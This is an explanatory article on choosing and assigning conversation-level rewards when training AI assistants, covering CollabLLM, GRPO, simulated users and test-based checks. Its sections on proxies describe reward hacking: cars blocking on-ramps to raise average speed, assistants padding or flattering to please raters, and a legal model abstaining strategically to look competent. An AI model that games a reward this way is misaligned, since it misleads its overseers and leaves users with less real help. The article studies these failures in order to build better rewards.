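# Choosing the Reward for Whole Conversations When Training AI Assistants

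## What is a reward for a whole conversation meant to measure?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that produce text. Before releasing a model, a company trains it by having a person or another program score its text, then updating the model to make high-scoring text more likely. For most of this method's history, developers scored single replies. A growing body of research instead gives one score to the whole conversation, which raises the question of what that score should measure. Researchers have considered whether the assistant completed the task, how much work the user had to put in, how satisfied the user was, what the user learned, and how long the user kept talking. All of these are easier to measure than the good a conversation does, and training can improve any of these measures without helping anyone.

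*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who requests an image of a family having breakfast without saying what it is for. The table matters more than the food if the image is for a furniture catalogue, and the food matters more if it is for a cereal box. An assistant that can send only one reply has to guess the purpose, but one that can continue the conversation can ask about it first. That question looks poor when judged as a single reply, because the user wanted a picture and got none, but it may be the most useful thing the assistant wrote when judged by the final picture.

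M R and colleagues put a number on such a question. Let *h* be the conversation so far, *a* the question, *o* the user's answer, *y* the outcome and *U* its worth to the user:

$$V(a\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{o\mid h,a}\Big[\max_{y}\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h,a,o]\Big]-\max_{y}\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid h]$$

The left-hand term is the expected value of the best picture the assistant could make after hearing the user's answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. The right-hand term is the value of the best picture it could make now. Suppose half the people who send the breakfast request want a furniture advertisement and half want a cereal advertisement, and a picture is worth 1 if it suits the purpose and 0.2 if it does not. The best guess is worth 0.6 on average and a picture made after asking is worth 1, so the question is worth 0.4. The formula leaves out the effort of answering; the researchers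 limit the number of questions instead.

To test how many missing details an assistant could recover by asking questions, the researchers split detailed descriptions of photographs into individual details, hid up to 15 of them, and had a language model write a short, natural request from the rest. The assistant, a small open model named Qwen3-8B, could ask questions before writing a full description for an image generator. With no questions, it recovered 14.8% of the hidden details by guessing. With one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7%. After training with the share of details recovered as the reward, it reached 78.2% with the same number of questions. When the trained assistant wasn't allowed to ask any, it recovered only 13.6%, so training had improved its questions but not its guessing. Scoring each question separately would have required predicting which ones would help,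 whereas a score at the end can be based on the details actually recovered.

### Policy, reward, simulated user and judge

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the basic terms using a thermostat learning to hold a room at 70°F. Its *policy* is the rule that turns a situation (the temperature) into an action (heater on or off). Its *reward* is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement learning* uses the reward to improve the policy by trial and error. The thermostat starts by switching at random, and each update makes actions that led to more reward more likely.

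For an assistant, the policy is the language model itself, which takes in the text so far and gives probabilities for what comes next. In the usual training method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the assistant trains on that model's scores. Each training example is one prompt and one reply. The reply has no effect on the next prompt, which comes from a fixed collection, whereas a thermostat's action changes the temperature it responds to next. A conversation is more like the thermostat's case, because what a user writes next depends on what the assistant has just written.

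A fixed set of prompts can't supply replies to the assistant, and reinforcement learning needs a great many conversations. Each training step in the breakfast research used 8 requests with 32 conversations for each, and a run could last 300 steps, for a total of up to 76,800 conversations. Researchers therefore use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the person, usually with a goal hidden from the assistant. M R and colleagues gave theirs the complete description and told it to answer only what the assistant asked. One version answered every question, while an impatient version could end the conversation at any point. For broader conversation, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes taking goals from real chats by having a model read conversations from the WildChat-1M collection and summarize what each person wanted.

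A scorer must then turn the finished conversation into a number, the *conversation-level reward*. The scorer is often an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to do the scoring. The judge in the breakfast research answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the final description ("Is the car red?"), and the reward is the share of hidden details that pass. The judges in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* can see the goal, which the assistant never saw, and they grade the quality of the assistant's responses on a rating scale. Such a grade can cover far more kinds of conversation but leaves more room for interpretation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that a judge's verdict depends on both its instructions and how it interprets them.

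### What the user stands to gain

A score for a conversation should reflect how much it benefits the user, which includes getting a good result, wasting little effort, gaining some understanding or skill, and being free to make their own decisions.

Doctors and medical researchers have long had to distinguish the results they can measure from the benefits they care about. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, uses the example of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. A trial may report how much a statin reduces strokes and heart attacks, but a patient's benefit also depends on side effects such as muscle pain and on how much of them that patient will tolerate. He concludes that solving the problem of chatting well does not necessarily solve the patient's problem.

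Whether a trained assistant reduces people's effort can depend on how effort is measured. M R and colleagues had 76 people try to reproduce a target photograph by writing a request and answering the assistant's questions, sometimes with the trained model and sometimes with the untrained one. With the trained model, people came closer to the target, answered fewer questions (2.8 a round against 4.9) and finished sooner (440 seconds against 534), but they also read and wrote more (about 267 words a round against 195). The researchers caution that none of these measures shows that the work felt easier.

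The same exchange can also build understanding. Someone asked what the breakfast picture is for may realize they hadn't decided. M R and colleagues hope that good questions will make people's own knowledge and judgment count for more over the long run, but their study did not test this.

The least familiar part is the user's freedom to make their own choices. Any request leaves many choices open, and if the assistant makes them all without asking, few of the decisions in the finished work are the user's. Asking questions lets the user make some of them. But users may also want to leave decisions to the assistant, and insisting on consulting them about details like the wood grain would not respect that. The experiment provides little evidence about this because participants were copying a fixed picture and had no choices of their own to make.

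The parts can conflict. An assistant that writes a student's essay delivers a result with hardly any effort, but the student learns nothing. The five candidate rewards cover these parts unevenly.

| Candidate reward | How one computes it | Part of the benefit it could track |
|---|---|---|
| Verified task success | A check on the result, such as unit tests for a program or a known answer | A good result |
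| Interaction cost | Turns (a user message plus the reply), time, or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), counted as a minus | Little wasted effort |
| Satisfaction rating | A judgment by the user, a simulated user or an LLM judge | Any of the four, as far as the rater notices it |
| Learning gain | How much better the user does on a test after the conversation than before | Understanding or skill |
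| Engagement or length | Messages, minutes, return visits | None directly; at best a sign that the user found something worthwhile |

None of the rewards in the table measures freedom directly. The recovered-details reward comes closest, because it checks whether the details of the result match what the user had in mind. A reward based on interaction cost can penalize the same ten extra minutes that a reward based on engagement counts as a gain.

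Users often don't say how satisfied they are, which makes satisfaction hard to observe even though it seems like the natural overall measure. For example, a user who sees that an answer is incomplete may rephrase the request without complaining. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) addresses this by training simulated users to produce an unspoken reaction and a numerical rating for every reply. Other methods, including CollabLLM, combine several of the measures into one number.

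### How a good measure goes bad

Each of the five is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the benefit we care about. The standard worry about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the popular wording that Lambert quotes, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In call centres, for example, short calls usually mean that the agent solved the problem quickly, so managers reward them. Calls then get shorter, partly because some agents hang up on customers.

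*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under some ordinary starting policy. *Reward hacking* happens when a policy trained to raise the proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the starting policy had. The paper's clearest example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars move among human drivers. The aim is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But training on average speed taught the self-driving cars to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The commute-time score came out some 25 times worse than under normal driving.

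Speed and commute time were correlated in ordinary driving, because human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on an on-ramp. Their behaviour therefore contained no cases that could have exposed the gap between the two measures. Optimization then led the cars to stop there. The same problem can arise in conversations. In ordinary logs, users who end with warm thanks have probably got what they came for. But if a model is trained to get thanks, complimenting the user may work just as well as helping.

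Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a proxy can be trusted:

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta\tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here Δ*R* is the gain in true reward over the starting policy, and Δ*R̃* is the gain in the proxy. Each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under the starting policy, *r* is the correlation between the two rewards, and χ² measures how far behaviour has moved from that policy. With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 4, the square root that the formula subtracts is 1.2, so the proxy has to rise by more than 1.2 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any real gain. More training tends to raise both the proxy and the subtracted term.

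In a language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Unrestrained training on the proxy lowered the true score from 16.37 to 9.16. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the score instead rose slightly, to 16.81. That penalty compares actions one at a time, which is enough when training on single replies but may not be over many turns. In a simulation of insulin dosing, policies that stayed close to the original on each dose still led to blood-sugar levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues expect a similar mismatch when developers train language models over long conversations.

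Lambert distinguishes this failure from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples. In this failure, the model does improve at what it is trained on, but it is trained on the wrong thing. The training score keeps climbing while real quality peaks and then declines. The same effect can occur without training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found it when they only drew several answers and kept the one with the highest score.

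*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) looks for a proxy whose increase can never lower the true reward. Across all possible policies, almost nothing meets this very strict standard except a rescaled copy of the true reward or a score that never varies. But a single number can rank outcomes perfectly well for one particular task, as *Optimizing the Score* concedes, and trouble requires both an error in the score and an optimizer able to exploit it. The practical question is how much a given proxy can be optimized before it stops tracking the true reward.

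### Four tests for a candidate

Anyone choosing among the five can put four questions to each. The recovered-details reward shows how they work.

For the breakfast research, the proxy tracks benefit in ordinary conversations almost by definition, provided that the hidden description contains everything the user wants. M R and colleagues also weighted the details by importance and got nearly identical scores (a correlation of at least 0.985). They acknowledge that neither the weighted nor the unweighted score shows how much a detail matters to a particular person, or whether a higher score would leave that person more satisfied.

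Checking whether the reward still tracks benefit after training takes a second measure that the training never used. In the human study, M R and colleagues used the similarity of people's final images to the target photograph. It improved by 0.016 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so the trained assistant's advantage carried over to real people but was small. A second measure can also fail. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal model that learned to abstain strategically, which made it look competent while it became less useful, and the diagnostic score meant to catch this rose along with the reward. The test set had only 84 cases, so this is more a warning than an estimate of how often it happens.

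*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains padding and flattery as easy ways to raise the score, since both tend to please a rater and are easier to produce than a better answer. Checkable results can also reward the wrong thing, because a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a lucky guess full marks. The breakfast research limited the number of questions but did not penalize extra words, and the questions grew by 22 to 37 words each during training. Much of the improvement was probably genuine, because an advantage of 6 to 17 percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for the number and length of the messages, although one of the four comparisons fell short of statistical significance.

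Choosing a reward for a whole conversation includes choosing how far into the future to measure its effects. Weisenthal imagines a medical community that prescribes statins by cholesterol level alone. A system trained to imitate those clinicians would not account for the strokes and heart attacks that statins are meant to prevent. The recovered-details reward covers nothing after the finished description. That is probably late enough for a one-off picture, but when a student brings every exercise to the assistant, most of the good or harm comes after the last turn.

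## How is an assistant trained on whole conversations?

A score for a whole conversation comes only after the last turn, but training works on individual replies, so any method has to assign credit from the final score to the replies that led to it. Some researchers score each reply by the conversations that could follow it. Others score only finished conversations, compare several that began the same way, and give every reply in a conversation the same credit.

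### Why good replies can add up to a poor conversation

Scoring each reply separately and adding up the scores is simpler, but it can rank a failed conversation above a successful one. Suppose a user wants a small program and leaves some requirements unsaid. One assistant writes code at once and patches it twice when the user objects. A judge gives the three replies 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, a total of 2.2, although the program never does what the user wanted. Another assistant first asks a question, which earns only 0.3 because it delivers nothing, and then writes the right program for 0.9, a total of 1.2. The failed conversation scores higher partly because it has more replies. Averaging removes the benefit of length, but the failed conversation still scores higher, 0.73 to 0.6.

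*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. A simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. An untrained model, without asking any questions, wrote one that also converted everything to lower case and dropped common words such as "the". The user objected, but the revised program still failed. A trained model first asked which word-splitting tool to use and how to handle errors, and its program passed every test.

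The researchers then scored the two opening replies in several ways. An LLM judge grading helpfulness gave the code a higher score than the questions. A correctness check gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the questions contained no code. The questions scored clearly higher only when the score included simulated later turns.

### Valuing a reply by what could follow it

CollabLLM, the training method in that paper, gives each simulated user a hidden goal *g*. Let *h* be the conversation up to the user's latest message, *m* the assistant's reply, *f* a possible continuation and *R\** the score for a whole conversation. The value of the reply is

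$$\mathrm{MR}(m\mid h,g)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P(f\mid h,m)}\big[R^*(h,m,f\mid g)\big]$$

This is the average score of the conversations that could follow from the reply. M R and colleagues' formula for the value of a question was based on the assistant making the best possible use of the answer. This average depends on what the assistant actually goes on to do, so a good question gets little credit if the assistant then ignores the answer.

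Averaging over every possible continuation is impossible, so Wu and colleagues estimate the value from a few samples. They use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play the user. They give it the user's goal and instruct it to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes such as a wrong date, and end the conversation once the goal is met. After each candidate reply, the simulated user and the assistant continue the conversation for at most *w* turns. They set *w* to 2 and drew three continuations per reply, so scoring one reply could take up to six further turns.

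The window limits how late a benefit can arrive and still count. The practice conversations averaged about five turns, so a question on the first turn that helps only on the last would earn no reward for that benefit. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* discusses a drawback of lengthening the window, which is that a simulated user's departures from real behaviour can build up over a long simulation. But one or two simulated turns may be too few to teach an assistant to ask questions that help later.

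### The reward

Wu and colleagues approximate *R\** for a conversation *t* with three terms:

$$R(t\mid g)=S(\mathrm{Extract}(t),\,y_g)-\min[\lambda\cdot\mathrm{TokenCount}(t),\,1]+R_{\mathrm{LLM}}(t)$$

The first is the task score, which compares the final solution in the conversation with a reference solution *y_g*, such as the known answer to a maths problem. The second is a penalty of λ for every token the user reads or writes, up to a total of 1. The third is an LLM judge's score from 0 to 1 for interactivity. The judge's instructions reserve the top grade for an assistant that is very engaging and asks all the relevant questions. Wu and colleagues also call this engagement, but the judge grades the assistant's manner, not how long the user stays.

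For code and maths, λ was 0.0005, so every 200 tokens reduced the reward by 0.1. A maths conversation that reaches the right answer in 1,200 tokens, with an interactivity score of 0.5, gets a reward of 1 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.9. One that reaches a wrong answer in 600 tokens, with full marks for interactivity, gets almost as much: 0 − 0.3 + 1 = 0.7.

The token penalty is capped, so with λ at 0.0005, text beyond 2,000 tokens does not increase the penalty. In the tests, the assistant's side of a maths conversation averaged between 2,370 and 3,400 tokens, depending on the model, so the penalty would often have reached its cap before the conversation ended. For documents, whose length varies more, Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.0001, so the penalty reaches its cap at 10,000 tokens.

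### Turning the scores into updates

Once each reply has a value, a standard algorithm can update the model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it turns out than the policy's usual result from the same position. Their algorithm, PPO, makes actions with a positive advantage likelier and others less likely, and limits how far each round of updates can go. For each action it maximizes

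$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where *A* is the advantage and *r* is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With ε at 0.2, the model gains nothing from making a good reply more than 1.2 times as likely as before, or a bad one less than 0.8 times as likely. Schulman and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it.

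Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, work from pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. Their method, DPO, needs no separate reward model and minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\Big)$$

Here *y_w* is the preferred reply, *y_l* the rejected one, π the model in training and π_ref a fixed reference copy. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect on training.

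CollabLLM pairs two replies to the same conversation so far and labels the one with the higher estimated value as preferred. DPO uses only this ordering, not the size of the difference. The differences could be small. In the document-editing data, preferred replies averaged 0.312 and rejected ones 0.246, with each value estimated from three short continuations.

Wu and colleagues trained four versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. For the first two, they generated practice conversations with GPT-4o playing the assistant. They trained one version to imitate the highest-valued replies and the other with DPO on pairs of replies (offline DPO). They made the other two by training these versions further, scoring replies that the model itself wrote during training. The imitation version continued with PPO, and the DPO version continued with more DPO (online DPO).

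### Results with simulated users

The researchers tested the models on three tasks. For document editing, they used 100 articles from the website Medium as goals and scored each result by BLEU, which measures how much the result's wording overlaps with the original. For coding, they used 600 problems and measured the share of programs that passed their tests. For maths, they used 200 difficult problems and had an LLM judge check the final answers. They compared the trained versions with the plain model and with the same model prompted to be proactive and ask clarifying questions. The table shows tokens in thousands per conversation and interactivity on a scale from 0 to 100.

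| Model | Documents: BLEU | Tokens | Interactivity | Code: % passing | Tokens | Interactivity | Maths: % correct | Tokens | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 32.2 | 2.49 | 46 | 9.3 | 1.59 | 22 | 11.0 | 3.40 | 44 |
| Proactive prompt | 35.0 | 2.18 | 62 | 11.0 | 1.51 | 33.7 | 12.5 | 2.90 | 46 |
| Imitation | 35.2 | 2.21 | 68 | 11.7 | 1.35 | 42 | 13.5 | 2.88 | 58 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 2.00 | 78 | 14.0 | 1.35 | 40.7 | 13.0 | 2.59 | 52 |
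| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 2.15 | 82 | 12.3 | 1.35 | 46.7 | 15.5 | 2.40 | 50 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 2.00 | 92 | 13.0 | 1.31 | 52 | 16.5 | 2.37 | 60 |

Wu and colleagues report that online DPO improved on the best baseline by 18.5% in task score, 13.3% in tokens and 46.3% in interactivity. These are averages of relative changes, which vary widely between tasks. The task score rose by 5% on documents and by 32% on maths, but the maths gain was from 12.5% to 16.5% correct, or eight more problems out of 200. The interactivity gain is also slightly overstated, because its maths part is measured against the plain model's score of 44, although the prompted model scored 46.

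Document editing shows the uneven gains most clearly. Compared with prompting, online DPO raised BLEU from 35.0 to 36.8 and interactivity from 62 to 92. The better task score added roughly 0.018 to the reward, using fewer tokens added another 0.018, and higher interactivity added 0.30. Almost nine tenths of the improvement therefore came from interactivity, which a judge scored. Interactivity was part of the training reward as well as the test, so its rise shows that training worked as intended, but not how much users gained. Although online DPO was the most interactive version, PPO did better at the task on both documents and code, with much lower interactivity.

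To test whether the simulated future turns mattered, the researchers trained other versions for document editing on different rewards. Some rewards scored only the immediate reply, using a judge's helpfulness grade, the task score alone, or all three terms of the formula. The version with all three terms is the fairest comparison because it is the same as CollabLLM with *w* = 0. Versions that simulated one, two or three turns ahead did better on BLEU, tokens and interactivity. Simulating more turns generally helped, but Wu and colleagues chose two to limit the computation required.

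The version trained only on coding also asked for clarification more often on a new task, answering questions about short stories. It did so on 53% of the ambiguous questions, against 16% for the plain model. But it also asked for clarification more often when it didn't need to, answering only 72% of the clear questions directly, against 90% for the plain model.

### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an assistant, without telling them which version they had. Participants picked a topic, made notes, and held at least eight exchanges with the assistant, rating it every three exchanges and again at the end. Compared with the plain model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. The share of people who rated their document 9 or higher out of 10 rose from 39.3% to 56.9%. Participants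 also spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions.

Users' comments fit these numbers. One user of the plain model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and a user of CollabLLM praised it for raising things they had never thought of. Another CollabLLM user said it asked for information they had already given.

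This is better evidence than the interactivity scores, because real people took part and the time saving did not depend on anyone's opinion. But the participants rated their own documents, and ratings are an imperfect measure of benefit. Participants also had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the study could not show whether a better assistant would have let them stop after three.

### One score for the finished conversation

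CollabLLM has to simulate several futures for every reply it scores. Many researchers instead let each conversation run to its end, score it once, and compare it with others that started from the same point. The usual algorithm is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators*, each training step took 64 opening messages, and the assistant held five separate conversations from each. Two LLM judges scored every finished conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was its reward *R_i*. GRPO turns this into an advantage:

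$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{sd}(R)}$$

Suppose the five conversations score 8, 6, 6, 5 and 5. Subtracting the mean, 6, and dividing by the standard deviation, about 1.1, gives advantages of 1.8, 0, 0, −0.9 and −0.9. The update makes every reply in the best conversation more likely and every reply in the two worst less likely, with the same kind of limit as in PPO. The group's average replaces PPO's estimate of the usual result, so developers don't need to train an extra model to predict it.

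The comparison is fair only if the five conversations are equally hard. When the researchers gave simulated users different personalities, they kept the personality the same within each group, because an impatient user could lower the score of an assistant that had done nothing wrong. The update should also not train the assistant to produce the user's messages. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains an assistant against a frozen simulated user, keeps those messages in the context but excludes them from the training loss.

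One training run in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* used about 100,000 simulated conversations. Afterward, 283 people compared assistants side by side. An assistant trained with a simulated user prompted much like CollabLLM's won 51% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. An assistant trained with a simulated user that had learned from real people's messages won 58%. CollabLLM did succeed in a test with 201 people, but the two projects used different rewards, algorithms and starting models, so we can't tell which of these choices explains why their results differed.

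A conversation's score can also be calculated from ratings of its individual turns. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* uses the simulated user's average rating across turns as the reward, while GRPO still compares whole conversations. Assistants trained on these ratings met more of the requirements in a test built from real requests than assistants trained on an outside judge's scores, and their training took less computation. However, averaging has some of the same weakness as scoring replies separately, because a tiresome but necessary question lowers the average unless later turns make up for it.

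### Which turn earned the score?

GRPO gives a good question and a clumsy remark in the same conversation the same credit. Working out which actions deserve credit is called the *credit assignment* problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, gives the example of a long task in which a wrong step on the third turn causes dozens of correct later steps to receive the same penalty. Such tasks can run to 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, far more than most chats. *PBSD* (2026) describes the shared score as a weak and noisy signal about any single turn.

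The model can still learn from a noisy score. If good questions tend to lead to better results, they'll appear more often in high-scoring conversations than in low-scoring ones, and over many comparisons the model will become more likely to ask them. But longer conversations contain more replies that share the credit or blame without affecting the result, so the model needs more conversations to learn the same lesson.

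Conversations of unequal length add a complication. Some versions of GRPO copy the conversation's reward to each of its turns before computing the mean, as *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) sets out:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i S_iR_i$$

Here *S_i* is the number of turns in conversation *i*, and *M* is the total number of turns in the group. For example, a group might contain a two-turn conversation with a reward of 1 and an eight-turn conversation with a reward of 0. If each conversation counts once, the mean is 0.5 and the advantages are 1 and −1. If each turn counts once, the mean is 0.2 and the advantages are 2 and −0.5, so training pushes the model harder towards the short success and less hard away from the long failure.

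Several methods try to divide the credit more finely. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026), which trains the simulated user rather than the assistant, gives each turn its own advantage while keeping the average over a conversation equal to its GRPO advantage. This requires a score for every turn, which can bring back the errors of judging replies in isolation. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) reduces that risk by dividing up the final score after the conversation has ended, based on the whole exchange. *SAVOIR* (2026) uses the Shapley value from game theory, which shares a joint payoff according to how much each player adds to different combinations of the others. It treats each of the assistant's messages as a player and estimates the value of different combinations by simulating how the conversation would continue.

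The most direct way to measure what a reply contributed is to compare it with an alternative from the same point in the conversation. Zhang shows that if researchers restore the exact situation before a turn, try both the actual reply and a substitute, and continue each under the same conditions, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the reply's contribution relative to the substitute. CollabLLM does something similar when it simulates how a conversation would continue after each of two replies to the same message. Wu and colleagues describe such comparisons as measuring cause, whereas training on the scores of completed conversations measures only correlation. That distinction holds for old chat logs but is overstated for GRPO, in which the assistant produces new conversations and varies its own replies.

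Chat logs pose a harder problem, because something outside the text may have affected the result. Zhang proves that in such cases researchers may not be able to tell from the text, the action and the outcome even whether the action helped or hurt. Suppose people who have already tried the obvious fixes give up sooner, without mentioning what they tried. A reply that suits them may then look bad in the logs for unrelated reasons. With a simulated user, researchers can return to the same message and hidden goal as often as they like to try another reply, but a real person will remember the first reply when the second one arrives.

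## Is completing the task enough?

Every method in the previous section needs a score for the finished conversation. The most obvious candidate is whether the assistant did what the user asked, and for some tasks a program can check this without relying on anyone's opinion.

### How a program checks the result

The simplest check compares the assistant's answer with a known one, which suits maths problems and factual questions. The program first has to find the answer in the reply, because assistants tend to surround it with explanation. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) used a small language model for this step in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They reviewed several hundred conversations by hand and found that this model, or the models that played the user and classified the replies, made errors in fewer than 5% of them. A matching answer doesn't show whether the reasoning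 was sound. A comparison that is too literal can also reject a correct answer, such as "half past two" when the answer key has 14:30.

For code, developers use unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave each function ten hidden tests, and a conversation earned 1 if the function passed all ten and 0 otherwise. Under this strict rule, an untrained Llama-3.1-8B completed only 22.4% of the tasks, though it passed 34.2% of the tests. Unit tests cover only the inputs that someone thought of, and slow or unreadable code can pass them. In *SWEET-RL*, a language model wrote both the reference functions and the tests, and the researchers kept a task only if the function passed its own tests, so a task stayed in if its function and tests shared a mistake. The researchers manually inspected the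 1,000 evaluation tasks, but there were 10,000 more for training.

When an assistant acts on the user's behalf, a program can check what the conversation changed. If a customer asks an airline's assistant to move a flight to Tuesday, the program checks that the database now has the booking on Tuesday and that nothing else is different. The check accepts any conversation that leads to that state, including one in which the assistant never mentioned the fee. If the user can act on the same records, a wrong final state may not be the assistant's fault. *EAU* (2026) describes τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the simulated user can do this.

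For web pages, Zhou and colleagues compared an image of the finished page with an image of a reference page. The CLIP model turned each image into a list of numbers, and the reward was the similarity of the two lists. Under this check, a page whose buttons do nothing scores as well as a working page that looks the same. The scores also fall in a narrow range. Training raised the similarity only from 72.4 to 77.7, so they also reported how often a page came closer to the reference than GPT-4o's page did. That rate rose from 33.8% to 48.2%.

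For documents, the usual check is overlap with a reference text, as in CollabLLM's document task. BLEU, originally a measure for machine translation, counts the sequences of one, two, three and four words that also appear in the reference:

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=\mathrm{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here *p_n* is the share of the document's *n*-word sequences that the reference contains, and BP lowers the score of a text shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L instead finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. The score is twice the number of words in that series, divided by the total number of words in the two texts.

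Suppose the reference is a notice reading "The meeting moved to Friday because the hall flooded." Two assistants each write a version:

| Notice | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "The meeting moved to Monday because the hall flooded." | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| "Flooding in the hall pushed our meeting back to Friday." | 0 | 0.42 |

The Monday notice would send everyone on the wrong day, but it differs from the reference by only one word. The Friday notice is correct and reads well, but it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so *p₃* is zero, which makes the whole score zero. Longer documents rarely score exactly zero, but they can still lose points for good wording that differs from the reference.

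Low BLEU scores are hard to interpret. In Laban and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved 99.4% of coding tasks when given complete instructions, but scored only 27.0 out of 100 on table captions graded by BLEU. The captions may have been poor, or good but worded differently from the reference captions. The same doubt applies to CollabLLM's BLEU scores.

### The case for rewarding success

Despite these gaps, a check on the result has a large advantage over a rating, because agreeing with the user, thanking them or writing at greater length will not make a failing program pass its tests. Zhou and colleagues had an assistant write several candidate replies at each turn and compared ways of choosing the best. An LLM judge improved the results only a little, even though it could see the reference solution. They found that length and formatting easily distracted it from whether a reply helped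 to complete the task. Checks on the result also cost little to run. ColBench, the project's set of tasks, needs only calls to language models and ordinary software for running code and displaying web pages.

The check should come after a realistic conversation, though. Laban and colleagues took about 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including coding, maths and summaries, and split each into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then adds one fact per message. An assistant that answers as soon as it knows the rate and the target will say three hours, but the correct answer is five because some snowballs melt.

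The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, models scored 39% lower when they got the instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they got it complete. The paper also describes the loss as a fall from 90% to 65%, which is only 28%, but its detailed results match the larger figure. Rewording the instruction wasn't the main cause, because models given all the pieces in a single message kept 95.1% of their original score.

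The models tended to propose complete answers too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on their earlier wrong answers. Their best attempts at a given task got only about 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. Repeating all the earlier information at every turn helped only partly. It raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 when the instructions were complete. Models that reason at length before answering did no better.

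Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on these models, the accuracy loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Training can also help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five small open models to wait for the full request and then answer as they would have answered a single complete message. It calls this kind of failure "largely closeable", although it tested on only about 100 instructions per task.

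A reward for success needs to count all the attempts, not just the best one. Laban and colleagues credited each conversation with its highest-scoring answer, so an assistant that gave four wrong programs and then a right one got full marks. That rule is reasonable for a test, since the models did badly even with scoring that favoured them. But in training, it would reward an assistant for guessing at every turn.

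### Training on verified success

Zhou and colleagues avoided this by scoring only the final solution. In their coding task, the assistant receives a short description of a function and has up to ten exchanges with a simulated user to work out the missing details. The simulated user can see the reference code and answers questions in plain language, but may not write code. The untrained model completed 6.9% of tasks when it had to answer at once and 22.4% when it could ask questions.

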